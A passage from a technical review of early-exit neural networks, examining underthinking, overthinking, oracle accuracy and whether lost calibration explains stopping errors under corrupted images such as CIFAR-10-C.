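| 1 | 2 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wrong, underthought |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Wrong, overthought |
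| 1 | None | 3 | Wrong, futile |

Nine of the ten images are solvable, so oracle accuracy is 90%. The network gets six right, or 60%. The two underthought images and the overthought one account for the gap of 30 percentage points.

Mehra and colleagues plot underthinking and overthinking as shares of the solvable inputs, not of all inputs. In the example, these shares are 22% and 11%, which add up to 33% rather than 30%. Multiplying the shares by oracle accuracy converts them into percentage points of accuracy, but oracle accuracy falls under corruption. For their 56-layer ResNet, oracle accuracy was 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and 80.1% on CIFAR-10-C. If underthinking rose from 10% of solvable images on clean data to 20% on corrupted data, the accuracy lost to it would rise from 9.6 to 16.0 points, which is less than double.

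The achieved accuracy and the oracle accuracy also have to come from the same network. Mehra and colleagues list oracle accuracies next to those of ordinary networks trained separately without early exits. The difference between the oracle's 80.1% on CIFAR-10-C and the ordinary ResNet's 66.7% is what perfect stopping could gain over an ordinary network, but it does not give the size of the two sets.

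### What a higher threshold changes

Suppose an engineer raises the threshold in the ten-image example. The two underthought images now continue to exit 3, which classifies them correctly. But two of the four images that used to stop correctly at exit 1 also continue, and exit 3 misclassifies them. The network now has no underthought images and three overthought ones. Its accuracy is still 60%, but it uses more computation.

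Raising the threshold can only keep the answering exit the same or move it later, as long as some exit still passes the threshold. Moving to a later exit helps when it corrects a wrong answer and hurts when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In experiments by Mehra and colleagues, more computation reduced underthinking but increased overthinking, and the gap to the oracle stayed about the same. Overthinking need not increase steadily, because the prediction for an input may be right at exit 1, wrong at exit 2 and right again at exit 3.

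A higher threshold uses more computation, and the more often later exits change right answers to wrong ones, the less accuracy that computation adds. Without this inconsistency, overthinking would be impossible, the last exit would be as accurate as the oracle, and raising the threshold would never reduce accuracy.

### Luck in the oracle

The oracle counts an input as solvable if any exit is right, even by chance. With ten classes, a random guess is right 10% of the time. Seven independent guesses, one for each exit in Mehra and colleagues' networks, include at least one right answer with probability

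$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$$

An oracle could reach 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a network that has learned nothing, but only about 7% on CIFAR-100, so lucky guesses matter much more on CIFAR-10.

Mehra and colleagues counted how many exits classified each image correctly and compared the counts with those of a random network with the same number of exits, simulated from a binomial distribution. If a random network has seven exits, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, no exit is right on 48% of images, one is right on 37%, two on 12% and three or more on under 3%. The trained networks did better than the random one, classifying a large share of images correctly at several exits.

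This rules out pure guessing but does not show how many of the oracle's additional correct images are right by luck. Those are mostly hard images, on which the exits may switch between a few plausible classes. If seven exits each picked "cat" or "dog" independently and at random for a blurred cat, at least one would be right 99% of the time. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) reports a real example from research on choosing among classifiers. Five simple classifiers were each right about half the time on an artificial two-class problem, and the best of them reached 53.5%. Their oracle reached 99.5%, compared with the 97% it would have reached with five coin tosses.

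Exits in one network are far from independent, though. If seven independent exits were each right on only half the images, at least one would be right on 99% of them. The oracle reached only 80.1% on CIFAR-10-C, so the exits must fail together on many images. A model that assumes independence therefore overstates how often at least one exit is right by luck, and the true frequency remains unknown.

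A more direct test is whether a right answer repeats. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), which studies how to choose between different ways of running a language model, calls an oracle over many options a "multiple-comparisons trap". On ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, two thirds of the options that a search had marked as valid failed once the answer choices appeared in a different order. The paper therefore adds a stricter oracle, which samples each option twice and counts it only if both answers are right. This removes much of the luck but also rejects some good options that occasionally fail.

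For noise corruptions, one could add fresh noise of the same strength to the original photograph and count an exit as right only if it classified both noisy versions correctly. The fresh noise is needed because an early-exit network normally gives the same answers every time it receives the same image. The gap between this stricter oracle's accuracy and the network's own would better estimate how much accuracy an improved stopping rule could recover.

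Oracle accuracy also depends on how many exits there are. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes the same point about choosing among several language models, where the oracle's advantage over the best single model depends on which models are candidates. If engineers attach another exit to a frozen network, oracle accuracy can rise but cannot fall. The extra exit might be right by chance on a few images that were previously futile, making them solvable. If the network still answers them wrongly, they now count as underthought or overthought, and the measured gap grows although no answer has changed. It is therefore safest to compare underthinking and overthinking between networks with the same number of exits.

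The gap between the oracle and the full network can also shrink because the oracle gets worse. Jazbec and colleagues tried to stop MSDNet from losing right answers with caching, which keeps the most confident answer so far. On CIFAR-100, caching cut the share of images that lose a right answer from 29.2% to 9.2%. However, oracle accuracy, the share of images that at least one exit classified correctly, fell from 87.4% to 81.4%. This drop accounted for most of the reduction in the gap, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without the oracle accuracy.

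Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, avoid part of this problem by asking how many of an exit's actual mistakes an earlier exit had right. If $C_m$ is the set of inputs that exit $m$ classifies correctly and $\overline{C}_m$ the set it gets wrong, their measure, hindsight improvability, is

$$\mathrm{HI}_m = \frac{\left|\overline{C}_m \cap \bigcup_{n<m} C_n\right|}{\left|\overline{C}_m\right|}$$

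For a VGG-16 with independent exits, they report that hindsight improvability exceeded 60% and that using this information perfectly would raise accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%. These two results are inconsistent, because reaching 82.9% requires correcting only 40% of the mistakes. Correcting 60% would give 88.6%. Hindsight improvability also relies on an oracle, so early answers that are correct by chance inflate it too.

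### Wasted computation and futile inputs

Underthinking and overthinking cover every avoidable wrong answer, but not all wasted computation. In the ten-image example, the network had the right answer for one image at exit 1 and still had it when it stopped at exit 2. This does not count as overthinking, although the computation after exit 1 was unnecessary. A network that ran every image to the last exit and never lost a right answer would score zero on both measures but save no computation. Kaya and colleagues' wide definition of overthinking does include this waste.

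*Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each exit decision instead of the final outcome. The premature exiting rate is the share of wrong answers at which the network stops, and the delayed exiting rate is the share of right answers at which it continues. The delayed rate therefore includes cases where the answer stays right and the extra computation is wasted. In tests on language models with early exits, rules based on logits or class probabilities had a much higher premature rate than delayed rate.

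He and colleagues' two rates do not correspond one to one with underthinking and overthinking. An overthought input adds to both, because the network continues past a right answer and then stops at a wrong one. A futile input also adds to the premature rate if the network stops on it early, even though no later exit would have done better.

By contrast, Mehra and colleagues leave futile inputs out of both of their sets. That makes sense for accuracy, since no stopping rule can get these inputs right, but it hides their cost. Kubaty and colleagues include that cost in their definition of the best decision at exit $m$. The network should stop if

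$$y_m = y \quad\text{or}\quad y_e \neq y \ \text{for all}\ e \geq m$$

where $y_m$ is the answer at exit $m$ and $y$ the true label. In words, it should stop if the current answer is right or if neither this exit nor any later one is right. A futile input should therefore leave at the first exit. The same applies to an input whose right answers all lie behind it, which should stop at once.

Mehra and colleagues' oracle instead sends every futile input to the last exit, which raises its average computation. For the 56-layer ResNet, the oracle used 26% of the full network's computation on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-10-C. Futile inputs, which each used the whole network, made up 3.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 19.9% of the CIFAR-10-C images. Without them, the average falls to about 23% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on CIFAR-10-C. More than half of the apparent rise in computation therefore came from images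 that the network could not classify correctly at any exit.

### Underthinking after a full run

An input can count as underthought even if the network did not stop early. When no exit passes the threshold, Mehra and colleagues' confidence rule returns the answer from the most confident exit, which may come before the first correct one. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, exit 1 gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.70, and exits 2 and 3 give the right answer with confidence 0.65 and 0.60. The network computes all three exits but returns the wrong answer from exit 1, so the input counts as underthought.

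Mehra and colleagues tested thresholds up to 1.0. No confidence can exceed 1.0, so at that threshold every input receives the answer of its most confident exit. Underthinking can therefore stay above zero no matter how much computation the network uses. This cannot happen under the patience rule, because it falls back on the last exit. A difference in underthinking between the confidence and patience rules may therefore be partly due to the fallback rather than to when each rule stops.

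This matters most for corruptions that lower confidence, since more inputs then fail to pass the threshold at any exit. Underthinking might rise because the network stopped too soon on more images, or because it ran to the end on more of them and returned a wrong answer from an early exit. A higher threshold could help in the first case but not in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires recording both the last exit the network computed and the exit whose answer it returned.

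## The view that lost calibration is the cause

Mehra and colleagues attribute most of the unreliability of early exits under distribution shift to lost calibration. In their account, input corruption causes confidence to stop matching accuracy at every exit, so the network stops on answers that are less likely to be correct than their confidence indicates. Kubaty and colleagues write that better calibration is "widely assumed to improve performance" in early-exit networks, though they reject that assumption.

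The best argument for the view is that calibrated exits come with a guarantee. If every exit is calibrated on the inputs that reach it, then

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \text{stopped early}) = E[\hat{P} \mid \text{stopped early}] > \tau$$

If the exits are calibrated on a set of images, whether clean, foggy or noisy, the share of early answers that are right equals their average confidence, which is above the threshold $\tau$. But this guarantee covers only the error rate. A network with low confidence in everything could satisfy it by running almost every image to the last exit.

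If lost calibration causes underthinking and overthinking, both should rise where calibration gets worse and fall where it improves. Mehra and colleagues test both predictions experimentally.

### The 2022 experiment

Mehra and colleagues used two ordinary backbones, VGG-16 and a 56-layer ResNet. They followed the exit design of Kaya and colleagues, which has six internal exits between 15% and 90% of the full network's computation, plus the final exit. They trained each backbone and its exits together for 100 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images. They tested the networks on the clean test images and on all fifteen corruption types in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

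They compared three stopping rules. They tested the confidence rule with thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0, and the patience rule, which waits for successive exits to agree, with values from 1 to 5. The third rule, their own, uses nearest neighbours. At each exit, it finds the training images whose features are most similar to those of the test image (50 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100). The network stops if it predicts the same class for a large enough share of these neighbours as for the test image. If that never happens, it answers from the last exit.

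They also measured what perfect stopping could achieve, by letting every image leave at its oracle exit, the first one that classifies it correctly. For the ResNet, the averages over three training runs were:

| Test images | Ordinary network, accuracy | Oracle, accuracy | Difference in points | Computation used by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 5.1 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 80.1% | 13.4 | 44% |
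| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 83.6% | 14.7 | 45% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 42.2% | 60.3% | 18.1 | 62% |

VGG-16 showed a similar pattern. Its oracle reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10-C, against 70.4% for the ordinary network, and 61.5% on CIFAR-100-C, against 46.4%. The original caption calls the computation column a reduction, but the ordinary networks are listed at 100, so the column must show the computation used. Across both backbones and both corrupted datasets, the oracle used 51% of the full computation on average, so it saved about half, more than the 40% that Mehra and colleagues give in their text.

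All three practical rules saved computation on corrupted images, but they were only about one percentage point more accurate than always answering from the last exit and fell far short of the oracle. They were also less accurate than the oracle on clean images, but the gap was about 5 points wider on corrupted images on average. The increase was larger on CIFAR-100, and raising the threshold did not close the gap.

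An increase of 5 points means 500 more avoidable wrong answers per 10,000 images, although some of these may count as avoidable only because the oracle's score includes lucky guesses.

### From calibration error to stopping errors

Mehra and colleagues then measured the RMS calibration error of each exit. Corruption raised it at every exit, for both backbones and both datasets. They call this loss of calibration the primary cause of underthinking, because an early exit that is overconfident in a wrong answer stops the network before it reaches an exit that would have been right.

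Mehra and colleagues also use inconsistency between exits to explain overthinking. Under corruption, the network classified more images correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one, so continuing past a correct answer was more likely to replace it with a wrong one. They attribute this inconsistency to lost calibration as well.

The explanation of underthinking requires early exits to be overconfident. RMS error cannot show this because it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but other work makes it plausible. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examined exits on BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, in a task with two possible answers. At the fourth layer, the probability assigned to the wrong answer was above 0.7 for about 12% of the examples. With an exit threshold of 0.7, the network would stop at that layer and give the wrong answer for all of these examples.

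It is less clear that early exits are worse calibrated than late ones. Mehra and colleagues describe the earlier exits as the least trustworthy on corrupted data. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) likewise argue in *Know What You Don't Know* that early exits are especially prone to overconfidence because they work with less refined features. But Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) found the opposite pattern in *QUTE* when they compared separate networks of different depths. They trained four ResNets, with one to four stacks of layers, on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. ECE was 3–6% on clean images, and on corrupted images it rose to 25–28% for the three smaller networks and 43% for the deepest.

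The corrupted images were hard to classify, with accuracy between 20 and 27%, and a shallow network trained alone may behave differently from an exit at the same depth in a larger network. Still, the results suggest that running more layers does not prevent the loss of calibration. If the later exits of an early-exit network are also badly calibrated, a threshold strict enough to prevent mistakes at the early exits will only shift some of them to later exits.

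The weakest step in the explanation is the link from calibration to inconsistency. Inconsistency depends only on which class each exit predicts. Rescaling the confidence at every exit until the calibration error was zero would still leave the same images classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. Lost calibration therefore cannot produce inconsistency by itself. More likely, both result from the way corruption changes the network's features.

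Poor calibration can still contribute to overthinking. When an exit's confidence in a correct answer is too low, the network continues to later exits, which may give a wrong answer instead.

Lost calibration also does not easily explain why underthinking and overthinking increased under all three stopping rules, since only one of them uses confidence. To explain why the nearest-neighbour rule failed, Mehra and colleagues plotted the features of clean images and images with Gaussian noise in two dimensions. The noisy images often lay close to training images from a single wrong class, so their neighbours agreed with each other and the network stopped early on the wrong answer.

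A supporter of the calibration view could reply that agreement among neighbours is also a form of confidence. If 90% of the neighbours agree, the answer should be right about 90% of the time, but on noisy images it isn't. The results for all three rules would then fit the view. But adjusting the softmax probabilities would repair only the confidence rule.

### Training with AugMix

Mehra and colleagues retrained their networks with AugMix, a training method by Hendrycks and colleagues, to test whether better calibration reduces stopping errors. AugMix makes three distorted copies of each training image, applying one to three random operations to each copy, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels. It then blends the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original image. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur and changes in brightness or contrast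 so that the benchmark's corruptions would still be new to the network.

AugMix makes two such versions of each image and adds a consistency term to the usual loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{aug1}};\, p_{\text{aug2}})$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_{\text{aug1}}$ and $p_{\text{aug2}}$ are the class probabilities for the original and the two versions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three sets of probabilities are from their average $M$:

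$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}} \| M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{aug1}} \| M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{aug2}} \| M]\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. JS is zero when the network gives all three images the same probabilities, so the term penalises a network whose output changes when an image is distorted.

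Mehra and colleagues added the term at every exit. It compares versions of an image only at the same exit, yet inconsistency between exits fell. Calibration error, underthinking and overthinking also fell on both clean and corrupted images. Accuracy on corrupted images rose for the oracle and the practical rules, and the gap between them narrowed but stayed wider than on clean images. Mehra and colleagues show these results as curves and do not give the size of the improvements.

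All the measures changed as the calibration view predicts. But AugMix also makes a network much more accurate on corrupted images, so the stopping may have improved for that reason rather than because of better calibration. The figures below, from the original AugMix experiments, show the size of both effects, averaged over four networks without early exits.

| | Standard training | Mixup | Adversarial training | AugMix |
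|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 5.1% |
| Error rate, CIFAR-10-C | 29.0% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 12.5% |
| RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 13.9% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C | 23.0% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 8.5% |

AugMix cut both the error rate and the calibration error on corrupted images by more than half. Hendrycks and colleagues tested its parts separately on one of the four networks, a Wide ResNet. Training on blends of distorted images reduced the network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the varied training images.

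Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, would make a more informative comparison. It halved the calibration error on corrupted images but left the error rate almost unchanged, so if an early-exit network trained this way underthought much less on those images, better calibration would be the likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect because adversarial training makes clean images much harder for the network. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, has a smaller effect on the error rate than AugMix but improves calibration on corrupted images nearly as much. Mehra and colleagues did not try adversarial training or Mixup.

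Adapting the batch-normalisation statistics to the corrupted images raised accuracy by about ten points but barely changed calibration, underthinking or overthinking. This favours the calibration view, because it suggests that higher accuracy alone does not improve decisions about when to exit.

### Temperature scaling on edge devices

Calibration matters in systems that split a network between a small device and a server, because the device has to send the server the images it cannot classify reliably. Pacheco, Couto and Simeone (2021) tested this in *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks*, using a version of AlexNet with an early exit after its first layer. The device runs that layer and the exit, and answers if the exit's confidence is above a target $p_{\text{tar}}$. Otherwise, a cloud server runs the remaining layers.

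The same number serves as both the exit threshold and the target accuracy, which makes sense only if the exit is calibrated. Pacheco and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 and fitted a temperature to the early exit on 3,000 validation images. Without temperature scaling, the device's accuracy on the images it classified itself fell short of the target. With scaling, the device classified fewer images itself, and its accuracy on them was close to or above the target at every setting.

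They also introduced two measures of whether such a system meets its requirements, calculated over batches of 512 test images. The inference outage probability is the share of batches in which the device's accuracy misses the target:

$$P(\text{accuracy on device} < p_{\text{tar}})$$

The missed deadline probability also includes time. It counts a batch as a failure if it takes longer than a limit $t_{\text{tar}}$, or if the accuracy of the device and the server together misses the target:

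$$P(\text{time} > t_{\text{tar}} \ \text{or} \ \text{total accuracy} < p_{\text{tar}})$$

For targets just below 0.875, the calibrated exit had no outages, while the uncalibrated one failed in about 40% of batches. At a target of 0.85, the uncalibrated system missed its requirements in at least 70% of batches however much time it had, but the calibrated system could reduce this to 10%. These percentages are rough because 7,000 test images make only about fourteen batches.

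At a low target of 0.75, both systems were accurate enough, but the calibrated one could be slower because it sent more images to the server.

Pacheco and colleagues then added a second exit on the device, which made outages more frequent without calibration and less frequent with it. This fits the idea that every extra exit gives an overconfident network another chance to stop on a wrong answer, whereas an extra calibrated exit gives the device another chance to answer correctly.

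The comparison holds the threshold fixed and lets the amount of computation vary. Raising the uncalibrated system's threshold would also send more images to the server, and would probably improve its accuracy. The results therefore show that calibration makes a threshold easier to choose, but not that a calibrated network is more accurate for the same amount of computation.

In *On the impact of deep neural network calibration on adaptive edge offloading*, Pacheco, Couto and Simeone (2023) extended the work to more datasets and networks. They found that early exits were often overconfident and that calibration made the system more likely to meet its accuracy and time requirements. Temperature scaling is still used for such decisions, for example in *EdgeBoost* (Said and Landsiedel, 2025).

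The 2021 experiments used only clean images, and the abstract of the 2023 article mentions no test under distribution shift. A temperature fitted on clean images may do little to improve calibration on corrupted ones. When Lehmann and colleagues applied such a temperature to satellite pictures with heavy simulated cloud, ECE was 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024), which also uses calibration to decide when to stop, acknowledges the same weakness. It suggests updating the calibration continually with fresh data, but this would require someone to label examples after the system is in use.

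Another option is to include unfamiliar images when fitting the calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that, for single networks, this gave the best calibration under shift. The images did not have to come from the task, but using them could worsen calibration on ordinary data. These results concern whole networks, and an exit would also have to stay calibrated on the images that earlier exits pass on. *CalexNet* (2025) addresses this by giving more weight in training to the images likely to reach each exit.

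### Laplace approximation and averaging across exits

Temperature scaling gives two images with the same logits the same confidence, even if one of them is unlike anything in the training data. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that also takes the features into account. Training normally produces one set of weights for each exit, although other weights would fit the training data almost as well. A Laplace approximation represents this uncertainty with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights would increase the training loss less.

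Meronen and colleagues apply the approximation only to the last layer of each exit, which keeps it cheap. For an image with features $h$, the logits $z$ then follow a normal distribution:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(W^\top h,\ (h^\top V h)\,U\bigr)$$

The mean, $W^\top h$, is the exit's ordinary logits. The matrices $U$ and $V$ depend on how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. The factor $h^\top V h$ is large when the features point in directions the training images rarely covered. To calculate the confidence, the method draws many sets of logits from this distribution, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. Unusual features make the sampled logits vary more, which usually lowers the confidence.

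In principle, this makes it better suited to corrupted images than temperature scaling. It should help less when corruption makes an image's features resemble those of another class, because such features are not unusual. The noisy images in Mehra and colleagues' plots often seemed to have features like these.

Meronen and colleagues also average the predictions of all the exits reached so far. At exit $k$, the network uses

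$$p_k^{\text{ens}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\,p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m}$$

where $p_m$ is the list of class probabilities from exit $m$. The weight $w_m$ is the computation needed to reach that exit, so later exits count for more. The network has already computed these predictions, so averaging them costs almost nothing.

They tested both methods on MSDNet, the backbone designed for early exits. The table shows the results for the largest of three model sizes, averaged over a range of computation budgets. The Laplace results use a temperature fitted on validation images.

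| | Unmodified | Laplace | Averaging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.4% | 75.3% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 17.8% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, ECE | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Caltech-256, accuracy | 64.9% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Caltech-256, ECE | 16% | 4% | 6% | 9% |

The Laplace approximation cut the calibration error by more than half on all three datasets, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The gains in accuracy came from averaging, which can change the predicted class as well as the confidence. For the smallest model on ImageNet, averaging raised accuracy slightly even though ECE rose from 1.9% to 5.5%. In these experiments, better calibration was neither sufficient nor necessary for improving accuracy at a given budget.

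Another experiment gives more support to the calibration view. On CIFAR-100, Meronen and colleagues used the combined method to decide where to stop but returned the unmodified network's answer at that exit. Accuracy was higher than when the unmodified network was used for both, so better stopping decisions helped even without better predictions. Better calibration may explain this, but averaging could also have improved the decisions by making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

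These experiments used each dataset's standard test images, not corrupted versions, but results from other networks give some idea of how the methods might perform under shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that methods that model uncertainty only in the last layer did worse under shift than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Lehmann and colleagues had more success with a Gaussian process, another method whose uncertainty depends on how far the features are from the training data. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at about the same accuracy.

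Ghanathe and Wilton compared an ensemble that averages the exits of one MobileNetV2 with an ensemble of separate networks. On a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, the exit ensemble had a 34% lower negative log-likelihood, a loss that is high when the correct class gets a low probability. This is surprisingly good for exits that share most of their layers, although each had some layers of its own. The measure combines accuracy with calibration, and the ensemble uses every exit, so the result does not show how well the network would perform if it stopped early.

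### Later measurements

No one appears to have directly replicated Mehra and colleagues' measurements. The closest later study is *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026), which uses a cascade of two separate networks instead of exits within one. A small network classifies the image if its confidence is at least 0.7, and otherwise a ResNet-18 does. The small network also had extra training on clean images to lower its confidence when it is wrong.

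Mitra and colleagues scored how well confidence selects the images to pass to the larger network, on a scale where 0 is no better than random choice and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.69 for clean images to 0.35 under noise. Under mild noise, the larger network was still 84% accurate, compared with 67% for the small one, so better selection could have avoided many of the small network's mistakes. Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor selection lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

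This supports the claim that corruption damages the stopping signal itself. It is weaker evidence on whether the extra training is a remedy, because in the version chosen for CIFAR-10, that training had raised the score on clean images only from 0.67 to 0.69.

Some of the accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. The cascade reached at most 58% under noise, which is less than the small network achieved alone under mild noise. Even random selection should give an accuracy between those of the two networks, and a score of 0.35 means selection was better than random. The drop in the score is therefore firmer evidence than the estimate of 19 points.

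On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks' accuracy to about 10% or less. Better calibration of the small network could have recovered very little of it, because the larger network was also almost always wrong.

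## The view that calibration is the wrong target

Under severe noise, Mitra and colleagues' cascade wasted computation by passing images on to a network that was also almost always wrong. Better calibration would not have prevented this, because a calibrated network has low confidence in such images, and the cascade continues when confidence is low. An exit's calibrated confidence gives only the chance that its own answer is right, but the decision to continue also depends on the chance that a later answer would be right.

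### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible stopping rule for a cascade of two networks. The same reasoning applies to two exits of one network. Let $\eta_1(x)$ be the chance that the first answer to input $x$ is right and $\eta_2(x)$ the chance that the second one is. Let $c$ be the cost of computing the second answer, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. The aim is to minimise errors plus computation:

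$$R = P(\text{stop, first answer wrong}) + P(\text{continue, second answer wrong}) + c\,P(\text{continue})$$

The best decision for one input does not depend on the others. Stopping on $x$ has an expected cost of $1-\eta_1(x)$, and continuing has an expected cost of $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. Continuing is therefore cheaper when

$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

In words, the network should continue only if the gain in the chance of being right exceeds the cost.

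Take three invented photographs of cats and a cost of 0.1.

| Photograph | Chance exit 1 is right | Chance exit 2 is right | Gain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Stop |
| Slightly blurred | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Continue |
| Heavily blurred | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | Stop |

Even if exit 1 were perfectly calibrated, with its confidence equal to its chance of being right on every photograph, no single threshold would make the right decision on all three. A threshold of 0.8 would send both blurred photographs on to exit 2, although exit 2 is barely more likely to get the heavily blurred one right. A threshold of 0.4 would stop on the slightly blurred photograph and send the heavily blurred one on, and both decisions would be wrong.

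Confidence alone is enough if ranking the inputs by $\eta_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\eta_1-\eta_2$. This holds, for example, when exit 2 is equally likely to be right on every input. If exit 2 had a 0.9 chance of being right on all three photographs, the heavily blurred one would gain most from continuing, and a threshold would work. Ordinary image classification seems close enough to this condition. When Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small ImageNet classifier with a larger one trained on the same classes, also using the larger network's confidence improved little on a plain threshold.

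With more than two exits, the best one minimises the chance of error plus the total penalty for reaching it. Comparing each exit only with the next one can miss it. Suppose three exits have chances of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.80 of being right, and each exit after the first adds a penalty of 0.1. Going from the first exit to the second raises the total from 0.60 to 0.65, but going on to the third lowers it to 0.40.

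### Where confidence fails

A running system can't use the optimal rule directly, because it would have to run the second network to find out how well that network does. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to use the first network's output to estimate the gain from running the second. Their most direct version learns to predict 1 when only the second network is right, −1 when only the first is, and 0 otherwise. Its inputs are the ten largest class probabilities, their entropy and the predicted class. *Is the acquisition worth the cost?* (Regol, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same choice between answering and running a second classifier, and derives a training loss that penalizes both errors and use of the second classifier.

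In one test, Jitkrittum and colleagues made the second network a specialist by training it on all the dog images in ImageNet and as few as 2% of the others. A confidence threshold kept sending it images of other things, on which it did worse than the first network, while the learned rules sent it mainly dogs. A version trained only on dogs could also assign high confidence to its predictions on images without dogs. So running both networks and comparing their confidence would not be a safe way to estimate the gain from the second on unfamiliar images.

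In another test, closer to heavy corruption, the training images of 10 or 25 classes in CIFAR-100 had random labels, so neither network could learn those classes. The confidence rule still passed such images to the second network. The learned rules did not, and they were more accurate over a wide range of settings because they used the second network on images where it could improve the prediction. The advantage also appeared in a cascade of three networks.

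To create distribution shift, Jitkrittum and colleagues varied how often each class appeared in the training data. In the most uneven version of CIFAR-100, 25 classes had 500 training images each and the other 75 had 50. In a milder version, 50 classes had 500. They trained an 8-layer and a 56-layer ResNet and tested them on the standard test set, where all classes are equally common. The learned rules did little or no better than confidence without shift, but they outperformed it under shift, with the clearest gain from the most direct version. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and the learned rule identified images from those classes and passed them to it. The paper reports these results as curves, without exact numbers.

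This is evidence that confidence can be the wrong signal under shift, but the shift is mild. The test images are as clear as the training images, and only the class frequencies differ. The learned rule was also trained on 5,000 held-out images, and the paper does not specify whether their classes were unbalanced, as in the training data, or balanced, as in the test data. If they were balanced, the rule had already been trained on the class frequencies used in the test.

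### What perfect calibration leaves open

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) brought the argument to early-exit networks in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2026) extends the argument with a theory of what calibrated exits can achieve.

An exit is calibrated in the strongest sense if its class probabilities equal the true probabilities for every image. Each image has only one set of true probabilities, so if every exit were calibrated in this sense, they would all give identical outputs, and the network could always stop at the first exit without changing its output.

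Confidence calibration is looser, because an exit can give a whole group of images the same confidence as long as that confidence matches its accuracy on the group. Later exits may then be better or worse than earlier ones. In the invented example below, exit 1 divides 200 images into two groups, and all three exits are perfectly calibrated.

| Images | Exit 1 | A later exit that splits a group | A later exit that merges the groups |
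|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 70 cats, 30 dogs | "Cat" at 0.7, 70 right | "Cat" at 1.0 for 50 images, 50 right; "dog" at 0.6 for the other 50, 30 right | "Dog" at 0.6, 30 right |
| Group B: 10 cats, 90 dogs | "Dog" at 0.9, 90 right | "Dog" at 0.9, 90 right | "Dog" at 0.6, 90 right |
| Accuracy on all 200 | 80% | 85% | 60% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the network stops early for group B and continues to the later exit for group A. If the later exit splits the group, correct answers in group A rise from 70 to 80. If it merges the groups, they fall to 30. Calibration error is zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

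Extra depth cannot do harm if every later exit keeps the distinctions that earlier exits made and only adds new ones, because choosing the best answer for each part of a group is always at least as good as choosing one answer for the whole group. Kubaty and colleagues prove a related result that, under this condition, the average chance that stopping is the right decision cannot fall from one exit to the next. However, they have no method for making a network satisfy the condition, and they consider it nearly impossible to check in practice.

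Ordinary training does not guarantee this ordering on unfamiliar images. The ordering failed badly in Kaya and colleagues' backdoored network, which lost most of its right answers in the last layers.

### A target that includes later exits

Kubaty and colleagues replace calibration with a target $t_m(x)$ based on their definition of the best stopping decision. The target is 1 (stop) if exit $m$ is right or if exit $m$ and all later exits are wrong, and 0 (continue) if exit $m$ is wrong but a later exit is right.

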